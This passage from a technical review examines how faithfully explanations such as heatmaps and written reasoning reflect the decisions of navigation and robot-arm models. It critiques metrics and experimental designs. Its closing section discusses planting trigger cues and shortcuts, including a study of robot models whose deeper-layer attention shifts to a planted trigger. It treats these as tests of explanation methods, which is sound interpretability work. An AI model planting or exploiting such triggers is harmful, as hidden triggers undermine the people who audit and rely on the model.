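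Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, steered the reasoning of two models without changing the models themselves. The newer driving model Alpamayo 1.5 acted on the corrections, and its collision rate in 300 difficult driving scenes fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, mostly did not act on its corrected reasoning. The corrections raised the share of accurate claims about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%.

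They then replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in 100 episodes:

| Reasoning the model received | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Opposite action ("release" for "grasp") | 91% |
| Wrong object | 87% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the test could have missed effects of up to about ten points. The gripper command changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, so the text did influence the arm, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the edits.

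When the model's own reasoning included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and barely moved in 76.1%. Some of the cases where it barely moved may not contradict the reasoning, because the gripper may already have been holding the object, or the intention may have referred to a later moment than the ten movements the researchers measured.

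*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) comes to a very different conclusion about the same model. A corrupted instruction lowered the robot's success rate, and giving the robot the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the loss.

The two results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could still read the goal there when its reasoning was wrong or missing. When the instruction was corrupted, only the reasoning contained the goal. A test of written reasoning should therefore alter the reasoning both when the instruction is intact and when it is corrupted.

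Nobody appears to have run this test on NavGPT or MapGPT, but MapGPT would allow a version of it without access to the model's internals. Each prompt contains the plan from the previous step, so a tester could change "go upstairs" to "go downstairs" in that plan and see whether the next move changes. This would show whether the agent follows its earlier plans, but not whether its move depends on the thought it writes in the same response.

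### Rationales that cannot have caused the move

In some designs, the explanation comes after the decision or from a separate part of the model. Lin and colleagues trained models to choose an action first and then explain it, which gave better driving and robot control than reasoning first. An explanation written after the choice might still be accurate, but changing it could not change the action, so the test above does not apply.

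*ABot-N0* (2026) describes a similar design for navigation, in which reasoning and actions come from separate branches. During training, the reasoning tasks shape the internal representations that the action branch uses, but the model does not have to write anything before it moves. *LightNav-0* (2026) cites a related finding from Aux-Think, another navigation model, that written reasoning helps most during training, because writing long texts at every step is slow and can make control worse.

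In *ExplaiNavility*, Raccagni, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation model to write a rationale for each move, such as "Go right towards the sofa". Another language model, Gemma, wrote the training rationales. It was given the views before and after a move and described the change in a fixed format, "Go [direction] towards the [object/s]". These rationales describe moves on the correct path but don't explain why any agent made them, and the object they name may just be the most visible one.

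The model also chooses its move without using the rationale. A classifier scores the available directions, and the language model generates the text separately. In the paper's example route, the agent's last rationale is "Go forward towards the hot tub", but its action label for the same step is "Stop".

Raccagni and colleagues measure success, path efficiency, path length and distance from the goal, but they don't test faithfulness. On R2R's unseen validation buildings, the model succeeded in 67% of episodes, compared with 64% when they trained it without rationales. This improvement is evidence of what Foutter and colleagues call functional reasoning, but not evidence that the agent turned right because of the sofa.

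### Scores for written explanations

COMP and SUFF require a set of important words or image regions, which a written explanation does not supply directly. The sentence "I turned left because the kitchen is on the left" may depend on the word "kitchen" in the instruction, on the image, or on neither. Ambsdorf proposed three scores that use integrated gradients to identify which inputs the explanation itself depends on.

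**Attribution-Similarity** compares the inputs behind the answer with the inputs behind the explanation. Suppose the importance scores for "left", "stove" and "kitchen" are 4, 3 and 0 for the agent's move, and 0, 3 and 4 for its explanation. A common measure of how well two such lists match is cosine similarity:

(4×0 + 3×3 + 0×4) / (5 × 5) = 0.36

Identical lists would score 1. The low value suggests that the explanation draws on different information from the decision.

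**NLE-Sufficiency** and **NLE-Comprehensiveness** (NLE stands for natural language explanation) use the inputs that matter most to the explanation as the rationale, then apply SUFF and COMP to the answer.

Ambsdorf tested the scores on a model that answers questions about images and then explains its answers. The part that writes the explanation normally receives the question and the predicted answer, so it could produce a justification without drawing on the part that made the decision. Removing these inputs should make the explanations more faithful. Attribution-Similarity rose only for the text input on one of the two datasets, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores did not necessarily change with it.

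A high Attribution-Similarity is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. All three scores require gradients, so they could be applied to an open model such as Qwen2.5-VL but not to GPT-4.

### DEFT and its surrogates

DEFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, sets the agent's own account aside and explains its behaviour from outside. They tested it on NavGPT, MapGPT and NavGPT-2. The last is an open model, but they treated it as closed for the comparison. To produce a heatmap, the method works as follows:

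1. Run the agent several times on a random tenth of the R2R training instructions and record its routes.
2. Train four surrogates, each on a different set of recorded routes. Each surrogate is a version of Rec-VLN-BERT.
3. For a given decision, compute integrated gradients for the pixels of the current view in each surrogate.
4. Average the four maps.

The averaging is meant to cancel out features that only one surrogate relies on. DEFT's main practical advantage is speed. HSIC, which queries the agent itself with more than 750 altered images, would take about 125 minutes and cost $3.73 for a single MapGPT heatmap. DEFT takes 102 seconds once all four surrogates are trained, which takes just under ten hours.

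### Insertion, deletion and µFidelity

Although the heatmaps come from surrogates, Wang and colleagues score them on the original agents. They use three measures:

- **Insertion** starts from a blank image and adds the pixels that the map ranks highest. The score is the share of decisions in which the agent makes its original choice. Higher is better.
- **Deletion** blurs the highest-ranked pixels in the full image and records the same share. Lower is better.
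- **µFidelity** masks many random sets of pixels. It is the correlation between the total importance of each set and how much the agent's output changes.

The insertion and deletion scores are each one minus the corresponding flip score in the word benchmark, so a deletion score of 0.76 means that the agent changed 24% of its decisions.

The next table gives insertion and deletion scores with a quarter of the pixels, followed by µFidelity. Guided-IG is a variant of integrated gradients, and SMDL searches for a small set of important regions. Wang and colleagues print µFidelity in thousandths, so MapGPT's score appears as 69.2 in their paper, but the table here shows the actual correlations.

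| Method | NavGPT | MapGPT | NavGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 / 0.76 / −0.101 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.024 | 0.76 / 0.80 / −0.006 |
| Guided-IG | 0.71 / 0.81 / −0.029 | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.038 | 0.77 / 0.80 / −0.008 |
| SMDL | 0.69 / 0.72 / −0.010 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.030 | 0.76 / 0.79 / 0.000 |
| HSIC | – | – | 0.74 / 0.75 / −0.006 |
| DEFT | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.013 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.069 | 0.78 / 0.75 / 0.001 |

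DEFT has the best insertion score for every agent, but its lead over the next method is always 0.01. On deletion, SMDL scores better than DEFT on NavGPT, and HSIC ties with DEFT on NavGPT-2. The test set has 216 routes, or roughly 1,300 decisions if the agents take about six steps each. With that many decisions, a share of 0.75 would vary by about 0.01 by chance alone.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that the uncertainty is larger. Integrated gradients on one surrogate should be the same method as DEFT with one surrogate. The results agree for NavGPT and MapGPT, but for NavGPT-2 the deletion score is 0.80 in the comparison of methods and 0.74 in the comparison of ensemble sizes. The 0.74 is better than the 0.75 that DEFT achieves with four surrogates.

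DEFT is the only method with a positive µFidelity for all three agents, but the correlations are tiny. Even MapGPT's 0.069 means that the heatmap accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in how the agent responds to masking. Distinguishing NavGPT-2's correlation of 0.0013 from zero would take about 2.5 million independent masks. Part of the reason may be that the agent's action, the only output testers can see, is too coarse a measure of change for even a perfect map to reach a high correlation.

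### What reruns do to the scores

An agent that acts partly at random sometimes changes its decision even when the image is unchanged. Wang and colleagues measured this instability by running each agent repeatedly and comparing the routes with normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which is 1 for identical routes and approaches 0 as they diverge. NavGPT scored 0.60 against its own reruns, MapGPT 0.58 and NavGPT-2 0.99.

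These figures describe whole routes, and one changed decision early on can alter everything after it. They don't show how often a single decision repeats, which is what insertion and deletion need as a baseline. Suppose an agent at a junction goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Two runs with the same image then agree with probability:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A deletion score of 0.68 would look like evidence that blurring the doorway had changed 32% of the agent's decisions, even though blurring had no effect. Altering an image can even raise the agreement. If blurring made the agent go left every time, it would match its original choice in 80% of cases.

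The remedy is to repeat every decision with the original image and subtract the deletion score from the rate at which the agent makes the same choice again. If that rate is 80% for NavGPT, DEFT's deletion score of 0.76 reflects a real change of only four points, and SMDL's 0.72 reflects a change of eight. At the cost per query that Wang and colleagues give for MapGPT, one rerun of 1,300 decisions would cost about $6.50 and take under four hours. Another run, with the same amount of each image covered at random, would cost the same and provide a chance baseline.

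NavGPT-2, by contrast, almost always repeats its route. Blurring a quarter of the pixels left 75% to 80% of its decisions unchanged, whichever method chose the pixels. Showing only the top-ranked quarter left 74% to 78% unchanged. Agreement did not trend upward as more pixels were added, although it must be close to complete once the whole image is visible.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the less important regions distract the agent. Another possibility is that any blank or blurred area disturbs some decisions, and that most others do not depend on which part of the image is visible. A random heatmap would then get almost the same scores.

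### Whose explanation is it?

A surrogate can choose the same moves as the agent for different reasons. The risk is especially clear with NavGPT, where other models turn each view into text and GPT-4 receives only that text. A heatmap from a surrogate that processes image features may highlight a stone banister that is missing from the description. Blurring the banister might still change the description, and therefore the agent's move, but the heatmap would not show which words GPT-4 relied on.

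The training also pulls the surrogates away from the agent. The loss has three parts:

L = L_IL + L_PI + L_RL

The first part rewards copying the agent's actions, the second rewards following the shortest path to the goal, and the third rewards progress, staying close to the right route and stopping in the right place. Wang and colleagues add the second and third parts because an unstable agent is hard to imitate. But when NavGPT goes down a staircase it should have climbed, the first part rewards the surrogate for going down and the second rewards it for going up. The surrogates are therefore likely to resemble the agent least when it makes a mistake, which is when a developer most needs an explanation.

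The evidence that the surrogates resemble the agents is that they take similar routes. The average nDTW between surrogate and agent was 0.55 for NavGPT, 0.61 for MapGPT and 0.80 for NavGPT-2. The first two scores are close to those between repeated runs of the same agent. However, any two competent navigators that follow the same instruction will take similar routes. The missing baseline is an ordinary Rec-VLN-BERT not trained on the agent's routes. If it scored 0.50 against NavGPT, training the surrogate to imitate NavGPT would have raised the similarity by only 0.05.

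A heatmap can score well even when the surrogates' routes differ from the agent's. In one NavGPT episode, the routes were very different (nDTW 0.19), yet the heatmap scored 0.80 on insertion and 0.20 on deletion. In another, with an nDTW of 0.06, the instruction mentioned a walkway but the heatmap highlighted vases, wall decorations and stairs, and it scored 0.29 on insertion and 0.71 on deletion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map like this may reflect the surrogates' biases rather than the agent's reasoning. Each of these scores covers only a handful of steps, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence.

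A surrogate may be unnecessary for measuring the effect of words, because a tester can delete one word at a time from the instruction and ask the closed agent to choose again. At MapGPT's rate of about ten seconds and half a cent per query, testing a 30-word instruction would take five minutes and cost 15 cents per decision. An unstable agent would need several repeats of each query, but the result would describe the agent itself rather than a surrogate.

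### Finding the critical steps

DEFT also looks for the steps where a decision matters most. A second output, the mask head, learns when it can replace the agent's action with a random one. It receives a small bonus for every replacement but has to keep the agent's total reward about the same. It therefore learns not to replace actions at steps where a random one would lower the total reward too much, and DEFT marks these steps as critical.

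The reward combines progress towards the goal, similarity to the correct route and a correct stop, so a critical step is one with large consequences for the route. Identifying critical steps helps a developer choose which decision to examine first, but it doesn't explain that decision. In the staircase example, it could direct a developer to step 5 without showing why NavGPT went down.

Wang and colleagues use two scores for these steps. The relative reward difference (RRD) compares the effect of replacing the critical actions with the effect of replacing actions at random steps:

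RRD = average of |R_mask − R_org| / |R_rand − R_org|

Here R_org is the reward for the original episode, R_mask the reward after replacing the critical actions, and R_rand the reward after replacing random ones. The other score, called fidelity, is the average of log p_d − log p_l, where p_d is the normalised fall in reward and p_l is the length of the longest unbroken run of critical steps as a share of the route.

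| Method | NavGPT | MapGPT | NavGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask | 3.65 / −0.45 | 1.01 / −0.24 | 2.48 / −0.40 |
| Value-based | 3.97 / 0.13 | 1.16 / 0.04 | 3.26 / 0.66 |
| Gradient-based | 3.79 / −0.46 | 1.06 / −0.96 | 2.80 / −0.41 |
| DEFT | 4.13 / 0.23 | 1.28 / 0.15 | 3.15 / 0.77 |

Each cell gives RRD followed by fidelity, and higher is better for both. DEFT scores highest in every case except RRD for NavGPT-2, where the value-based method scores slightly higher. That method uses a surrogate's estimates of each action's value to find steps where the best action is much better than the average one.

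RRD is an average of ratios, which tends to exceed 1 even when the changes for chosen and random steps are equally large on average. An RRD above 1 therefore does not establish that the chosen steps matter more than random ones, although Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. Suppose replacing any steps changes the reward by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The four possible ratios are 1, 1/3, 3 and 1, which average 1.33. With a single random comparison per episode, a method that picked steps at random would therefore score 1.33, which is higher than DEFT's 1.28 on MapGPT. The scores of about 4 on NavGPT are harder to dismiss, although a few episodes with a very small denominator could inflate them. Dividing the average change for critical steps by the average change for random steps would avoid both problems.

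The fidelity score depends on where the critical steps are as well as how much they matter. For example, a six-step route might have two critical steps that lower the normalised reward by 0.3 when replaced. If the steps are apart, the longest run of critical steps is one-sixth of the route and the score is log(0.3 ÷ 0.167) = 0.59. If they are next to each other, the longest run is one-third of the route and the score is log(0.3 ÷ 0.333) = −0.11. Wang and colleagues penalise longer runs to discourage redundant explanations, but this would also lower the score of a method that correctly identified two difficult moves in a row, such as finding the right doorway and then the right staircase.

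### The user study

Twenty people compared DEFT with a combination of the value-based method for steps and SMDL for heatmaps. A quarter were experts, half had some familiarity with the field and a quarter had none. Each saw eight episodes. In four of them, they answered two questions that measure plausibility, namely which explanation better matched their intuition and which better clarified the agent's reasoning. They preferred DEFT in 78% of trials on the first question and 75% on the second.

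Participants complained that SMDL's heatmaps often highlighted irrelevant regions. But SMDL has the better deletion score on NavGPT, so some of those regions may have mattered to the agent.

The other four episodes were failures, and participants had to find the cause. Wang and colleagues report that participants identified it in 64% of trials with DEFT and 30% with the alternative, and that neither explanation helped in the remaining 6%. Because the three figures add up to 100%, they seem to show which explanation participants found more helpful, rather than two separate success rates. The paper's appendix also words the question this way. Even success rates would depend on what the researchers took to be the true cause. The researchers could have tested a diagnosis such as "misinterpreted the staircase direction" by changing "downstairs" to "upstairs" in NavGPT's text input and rerunning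 the step several times.

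## Testing which inputs navigation models depend on

An erasure score tests the words or regions that an explanation highlights. If researchers knew what had caused a decision, they could compare the explanation with the cause directly. One way to find causes is to change an input and observe what the agent does. Researchers did this with navigation agents for years before anyone benchmarked explanations of the agents' decisions.

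### Agents without words or images

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the first R2R model with the instruction, the camera view or both replaced by zeros, and kept the rest of the design the same. Every version still received its previous action and a list of the available moves. The table shows success in unseen buildings after two kinds of training, one in which the agent always followed the correct route and one in which it followed its own choices.

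| Inputs | Trained on the correct route | Trained on its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and images | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

After training on the correct route, the agent without images did better than the full model. The agent with neither images nor instructions beat a baseline that succeeded 16.3% of the time by picking a random direction and walking up to five steps. Without either input, the agent could still learn habits such as never turning left immediately after turning right. When the agents trained on their own choices, the full model led by about eight points.

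These results show how well an agent can perform on R2R without one of its inputs. They don't show what the full model uses, because each agent with an input removed was trained separately. The full model might not have used the images, or it might have relied on details that caused errors in new buildings.

The problem persists in newer models. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that robot-arm models still performed well on a standard set of tasks after the researchers removed the language input. An explanation that gives every word a low score could be correct for such models.

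### Masking kinds of words

Zhu and colleagues trained agents on complete instructions and changed only the test instructions. They masked either the nouns, which they treated as object words, or six direction words such as "left" and "stop". As a control, they masked the same number of random words. Two of their nine agents, EnvDrop and Rec-VLN-BERT, later appeared in the word-erasure benchmark. The table shows how much of its original success each of these two agents lost on R2R.

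| Masked words | EnvDrop | Rec-VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Object words | −36% | −21% |
| As many random words | −31% | −8% |
| Direction words | −23% | −15% |
| As many random words | −11% | −4% |

Removing the object words reduced EnvDrop's success by 36%, but removing random words as a control reduced it nearly as much.

An average R2R instruction has about six object words and two direction words. Dividing the losses by these numbers attributes about 7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's success to each direction word and less than 4% to each object word. These estimates are rough because the effects of several words need not add up. They still provide a simple check on an explanation method, which should usually give direction words like "left" higher average scores than object words like "sofa" over many of this model's decisions.

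Zhu and colleagues also hid objects mentioned in the instruction from the agents' camera views. EnvDrop's success rate fell by 10% and Rec-VLN-BERT's by 5%, compared with 8% and 3% when the same number of random objects were hidden. Hiding all visible objects reduced success by 34% and 37%. The agents used what they saw, but the mentioned objects mattered only slightly more than others. A heatmap that always highlighted the mentioned objects would look convincing but probably be wrong about much of what these agents relied on.

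The results depend heavily on the model. In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) swapped "left" and "right" in R2R instructions, and Rec-VLN-BERT's success rate fell from 62.75% to 46.70%. Masking the two words lowered it only to 54.66%, so the model was using their meaning. VLN-BERT, a different model despite the similar name, ranks complete routes instead of choosing one step at a time. Its success rate barely changed, from 55.90% to 56.07%.

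For VLN-BERT, that is close to a known answer, so an explanation that regularly ranked "left" among the most important words would be hard to believe. Success rates can hide changes, though, because some episodes may have switched from success to failure while others switched from failure to success.

### Adding a clause with a known answer

Yang and colleagues criticised masking studies for measuring success over whole episodes. One early mistake can ruin the rest of an episode, so the fall in success may be a poor measure of how much the masked words mattered. Their own tests measure a single decision. As in their stopping test, they lead the agent along a shortened route, then record how adding a clause with a known correct response changes the agent's probabilities at the last viewpoint.

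The navigation model HAMT responded strongly to directions. Clauses such as "Turn left" raised the probability of moving left by 0.38, and "Turn right" clauses raised that of moving right by 0.44. Mentioning an object had much less effect. In 839 episodes, a clause such as "Walk towards the chair" raised the probability of heading within 15 degrees of the object by 0.069. A hypothetical agent that preferred to go straight ahead had a similar distribution of errors.

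Even 0.069 may overstate how well HAMT recognised the objects. The shortened instruction alone implied that the agent had arrived, and HAMT stopped about 65% of the time. Adding the clause reduced this to 37%, and some of the probability that moved away from stopping could have landed on the object's direction by chance. A control that added "Keep going" would separate this effect from object recognition.

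Yang and colleagues also compared agents by the average probability they gave to correct responses:

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7% | 27.1% | 11.1% | 23.6% |
| HAMT | 71.7% | 43.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

HAMT is the better navigation model, and most of its advantage here is in stopping and turning. These episodes would suit an explanation benchmark because the effect of each added clause has been measured. An explanation method that gave "chair" a high score and "turn left" a low one would contradict what Yang and colleagues found for HAMT.

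### Two valid instructions at one fork

An agent can respond correctly to a single instruction out of habit. In *NavBind*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore used pairs of routes that share a stretch and then separate. They cut each instruction at the fork and joined the description of the shared stretch to each of the two endings. The agent reaches the fork with the same history both times, and only the rest of the instruction differs. This gave 3,252 test cases, each with known correct moves for both branches.

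The last column below shows how much more likely the correct moves were under the matching instruction than under the other one. The values are averages per output token, converted from the paper's logarithms.

| Model | RxR success | Same moves under both instructions | Gain from matching instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 1.3% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 131% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 44% |
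| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 55% |

Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate, but it nearly always made the same moves whichever branch the instruction described. A faithful explanation of those moves should give almost no importance to the words that distinguish the branches. The test covers only four moves, so Uni-NaVid may respond to the instruction in later moves.

Sun and colleagues also compared heatmaps under the two instructions by measuring the overlap between the brightest quarter of each, where 1 means the same regions are highlighted. For attention, the overlap was 0.86 for Uni-NaVid and 0.60 for StreamVLN, which fits their different responses to the instruction. For gradients, it was 0.45 for Uni-NaVid and 0.42 for StreamVLN. Uni-NaVid's gradient maps changed almost as much as StreamVLN's, even though its action probabilities barely changed.

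The comparison isn't quite fair to gradients. The attention maps explain the same moves under both instructions, while the gradient maps explain the left branch under one instruction and, say, the right branch under the other. A faithful map could change simply because it explains a different move. Computing both gradient maps for the same moves would rule this out.

### Comparing heatmaps with annotations

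Makowski and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their study of CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. For 200 decisions on R2R-CE, they marked the image regions that mattered for choosing the next move. They then made heatmaps with integrated gradients and with ISS, which blurs random patches and records how the moves change. The score is the share of a heatmap's brightest pixels that lie inside the marked regions. Each cell shows the score for the brightest 1%, 10% and 50% of pixels.

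| Model | ISS | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 / 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.46 / 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 / 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 / 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.37 |

The peaks of ISS maps agree better with people than those of integrated gradients, and the difference is clear for three of the models. For NaVILA, the methods agree with people almost equally at 1%, and integrated gradients agree better from 10% upwards.

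A random heatmap would score the share of the image inside the marked regions. The paper doesn't give that share, but the last figure in each cell limits it. If marked pixels are no denser in the dimmer half of a heatmap than in the brighter half, the share is between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. NaVILA's scores may therefore be little better than chance.

Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so these results don't show that ISS is more faithful. If a model turned because of the wallpaper, a faithful map would highlight the wallpaper and score worse than one that highlighted what annotators expected.

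Makowski and colleagues also use the scores as evidence about the models, arguing that precision of about 40–60% suggests the models are roughly as sensitive to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. But this inference is valid only if the heatmaps are faithful, while ranking the heatmaps by agreement is valid only if the models rely on the same cues as people. A low score could result from a poor heatmap or from a model that relies on unexpected cues, and the annotations are not enough to determine which.

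ISS may also have an advantage unrelated to the model. Blurring hardly changes a blank wall, so ISS will tend to highlight detailed objects such as stairs and door frames, which people also mark. A better comparison would mask the brightest tenth of each map with something other than blur and measure how much the probability of the original output falls.

### Deleting and reversing words

Makowski and colleagues deleted groups of one, three or five words from the instructions for about 100 decisions. They compared the most influential words with the part of the instruction that the agent should have been carrying out. The most influential word was in that part in 51% of cases for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA.

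No deletion changed the planned moves in 48% of AwareVLN's decisions, 32% of CorrectNav's, 20% of DualVLN's and 3% of NaVILA's. Every word in such a decision scores zero, so any ranking of the words is arbitrary. Makowski and colleagues suggest that AwareVLN inferred the missing text from its surroundings. It may also have been in places where no words were needed, like the corridor with one exit. In addition, ISS can't detect a loss of confidence that leaves the moves unchanged.

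The paper interprets NaVILA's result as strong dependence on the current part of the instruction. But the most influential word was in that part only 34% of the time, which doesn't fit this interpretation well. NaVILA may react to almost any edit to the instruction. Deleting only words like "the" would test this.

Because a model can often guess a deleted word, Makowski and colleagues also ran the test by replacing words with antonyms. NaVILA's later moves stayed fairly stable. AwareVLN, by contrast, depended more on the text near the end of the route and became unstable there however many words were replaced. The researchers could not identify why. Few landmarks have antonyms, so the test presumably measures dependence on directions and verbs better than dependence on words like "stove".

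### Blurred memory, one decision at a time and over whole routes

To test visual memory, Makowski and colleagues moved each agent along the correct route and blurred its past frames, oldest first. CorrectNav and DualVLN changed their moves more as the route went on and as more frames became blurred. The pattern was weaker for NaVILA and weakest for AwareVLN, whose written reasoning about progress may have made up for the blurred images.

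They then let the agents act on their own decisions to the end of the episode. The columns show success with different shares of the memory blurred:

| Model | None | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

AwareVLN, whose individual decisions had seemed less sensitive, lost 42.5 points, while CorrectNav lost 20.1. The percentages are consistent with 134 episodes per setting, which would give each a margin of error of about eight points. The gap between the two models at 90% is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences at 50% could be.

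The contrast is less paradoxical than it looks. Makowski and colleagues scaled the open-loop scores separately for each model, and they warn against comparing agents that plan different numbers of moves at a time. CorrectNav and DualVLN carry out three or four moves per decision, while AwareVLN and NaVILA carry out one to three, so the warning applies to comparing AwareVLN with CorrectNav. The more similar AwareVLN and NaVILA lost almost the same proportion of their success, 73% and 72%.

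The number of decisions could explain part of the result. An R2R path takes about 56 moves in continuous space, so an agent that makes two moves per decision needs 28 decisions, and one that makes 3.5 needs 16. Suppose blurring causes a fatal mistake in 3% of decisions for both agents. Although their individual decisions are equally robust, the first agent would have a 43% chance (0.97²⁸) of completing the path without a fatal mistake, and the second would have a 61% chance (0.97¹⁶).

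CorrectNav trained on its own failed routes, which may help it return to the path after a bad turn. An open-loop test never requires the agent to do this, because the tester puts it back on the route whatever it chooses.

Makowski and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and success have no apparent correlation. But with only four models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could easily exist. A heatmap can therefore correctly explain a decision without showing whether that decision affected the outcome. As Yang and colleagues object, whole-episode tests also can't show which decision an input affected.

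### What the robot-arm study validates

The case for ISS as a faithful method comes from Zhang and colleagues, who developed it for robot arms. Their simulator labels every part of the image as the arm, something relevant to the task, or irrelevant background. This allowed them to define the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR):

NMR = (highest-scoring patches in irrelevant regions) / (all highest-scoring patches)

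If 30 of ISS's top 100 patches are on the background wall, NMR is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues calculated NMR for one model, π0.5, on 41 tasks with five random seeds each, and compared it with the model's success rate. With the top 10% of patches, the correlation was −0.77, so the model tended to fail more on tasks where its decisions depended more on the background.

That was the strongest result of the five cut-offs they tried. It also combines 18 tasks from the model's training, with a 59% success rate, and 23 new tasks, with a 24% success rate. If new tasks generally have a higher NMR, the difference between the two groups would produce a negative correlation even if NMR didn't predict success within either group. Calculating separate correlations for familiar and new tasks would show whether it does.

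Object size could also contribute. Small objects are probably harder to grasp, and they leave more of the image as background, so even a random heatmap would have a higher NMR. Comparing NMR with the background's share of the image would correct for this.

The correlation therefore supports using NMR as a warning sign that a model may fail on a task, but it doesn't show that ISS identifies the right patches in a particular decision. A model with low confidence in its next action may be sensitive to any blurring, which would spread the ISS scores over the background even if the background hadn't caused the failure.

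Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by altering the background in 1,000 episodes and checking whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in the heatmap. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for the length of the internal vectors. ISS has a built-in advantage because it calculates its scores from changes in the action. A heatmap can also change at the right times and still highlight the wrong place. The comparison did not include integrated gradients, so it doesn't support preferring ISS to them.

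NMR would be hard to transfer to navigation because walls rarely matter to a robot arm closing a jar, but a navigation agent can use them to tell where a corridor leads.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also train a model on data in which an artificial cue reveals the answer, confirm that the model uses the cue, and check whether explanations identify it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, using words as the cues in text classification. Some of the most popular explanation methods did poorly even when the cue was simple, while one that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well.

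In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted visual triggers in 36 image classifiers, varying the triggers' colour, shape, texture, position and size. Six of the seven explanation methods they tested failed to highlight the whole trigger. However, a model may need only one corner of a trigger to recognise it, so a method that highlights only part of the trigger may still be faithful.

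Researchers therefore need to check what the model learned. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an image model trained to associate animals with backgrounds of sky or bamboo. When shown only the backgrounds, the model gave the associated answer 97% of the time. The study then compared heatmaps with the known background regions and showed the heatmaps to people, who did not convincingly reject the faulty model. So even a heatmap that reveals a shortcut may not lead its readers to the right conclusion.

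*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of a planted shortcut. As a model relies more on the shortcut, explanations should give less importance to the real features. Scores from the paper's own method correlated with the model's reliance on the shortcut at 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets.

Work on robot arms comes closer to navigation. In one real-robot task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), background colour in the training examples was often paired with one way of pulling out a book. The robot succeeded in only 44% of tests. It often failed because a white background led it to pull horizontally when another book was on top. Removing misleading examples and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. The study traced the fault to training examples and did not score heatmaps, but a faithful heatmap for a failure caused by the background should highlight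 that background.

*PerturBot* (2026) adds a control by pairing two kinds of edit. One changes the scene or instruction but not the correct action, and the other changes the correct action by a known amount. A model that relies on a shortcut will change its action after the first edit or change it too little after the second. The paper uses these pairs to score models, but they could also test whether an explanation predicts the model's response to each edit.

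The result of testing an attention-based explanation may depend on which layers are used. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) found that in robot models with a planted trigger, attention in the early layers looked normal while attention in deeper layers moved to the trigger. A heatmap from the early layers alone would not show this shift.

In a simple navigation version, developers could add "please" to most training instructions whose next turn is left. After training, they would add the word to instructions to go right at forks like those in *NavBind*. If the agent goes right without "please" and left with it, the word caused the change, and a faithful explanation of the left turn should rank it near the top. To test heatmaps over past frames, they could instead use a red rug that the agent passes three steps before the turn, so that the cause is in its memory but no longer in view.

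Such a test would still be easier than explaining an ordinary agent, because the method would only have to find a single decisive word. Real instructions spread information over several words and repeat it, as with the two mentions of the stove. The test would also use a specially trained agent, so a method that passed might do worse on the original agent.

Heatmaps cannot reveal a shortcut when a model errs because the feature it relies on is missing from the input. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training images, and it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the patch was not in the picture. Similarly, an agent that had learned to turn left when its instruction contained "please" might turn right because the word was missing,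 and scores for the words in the instruction could not show that.
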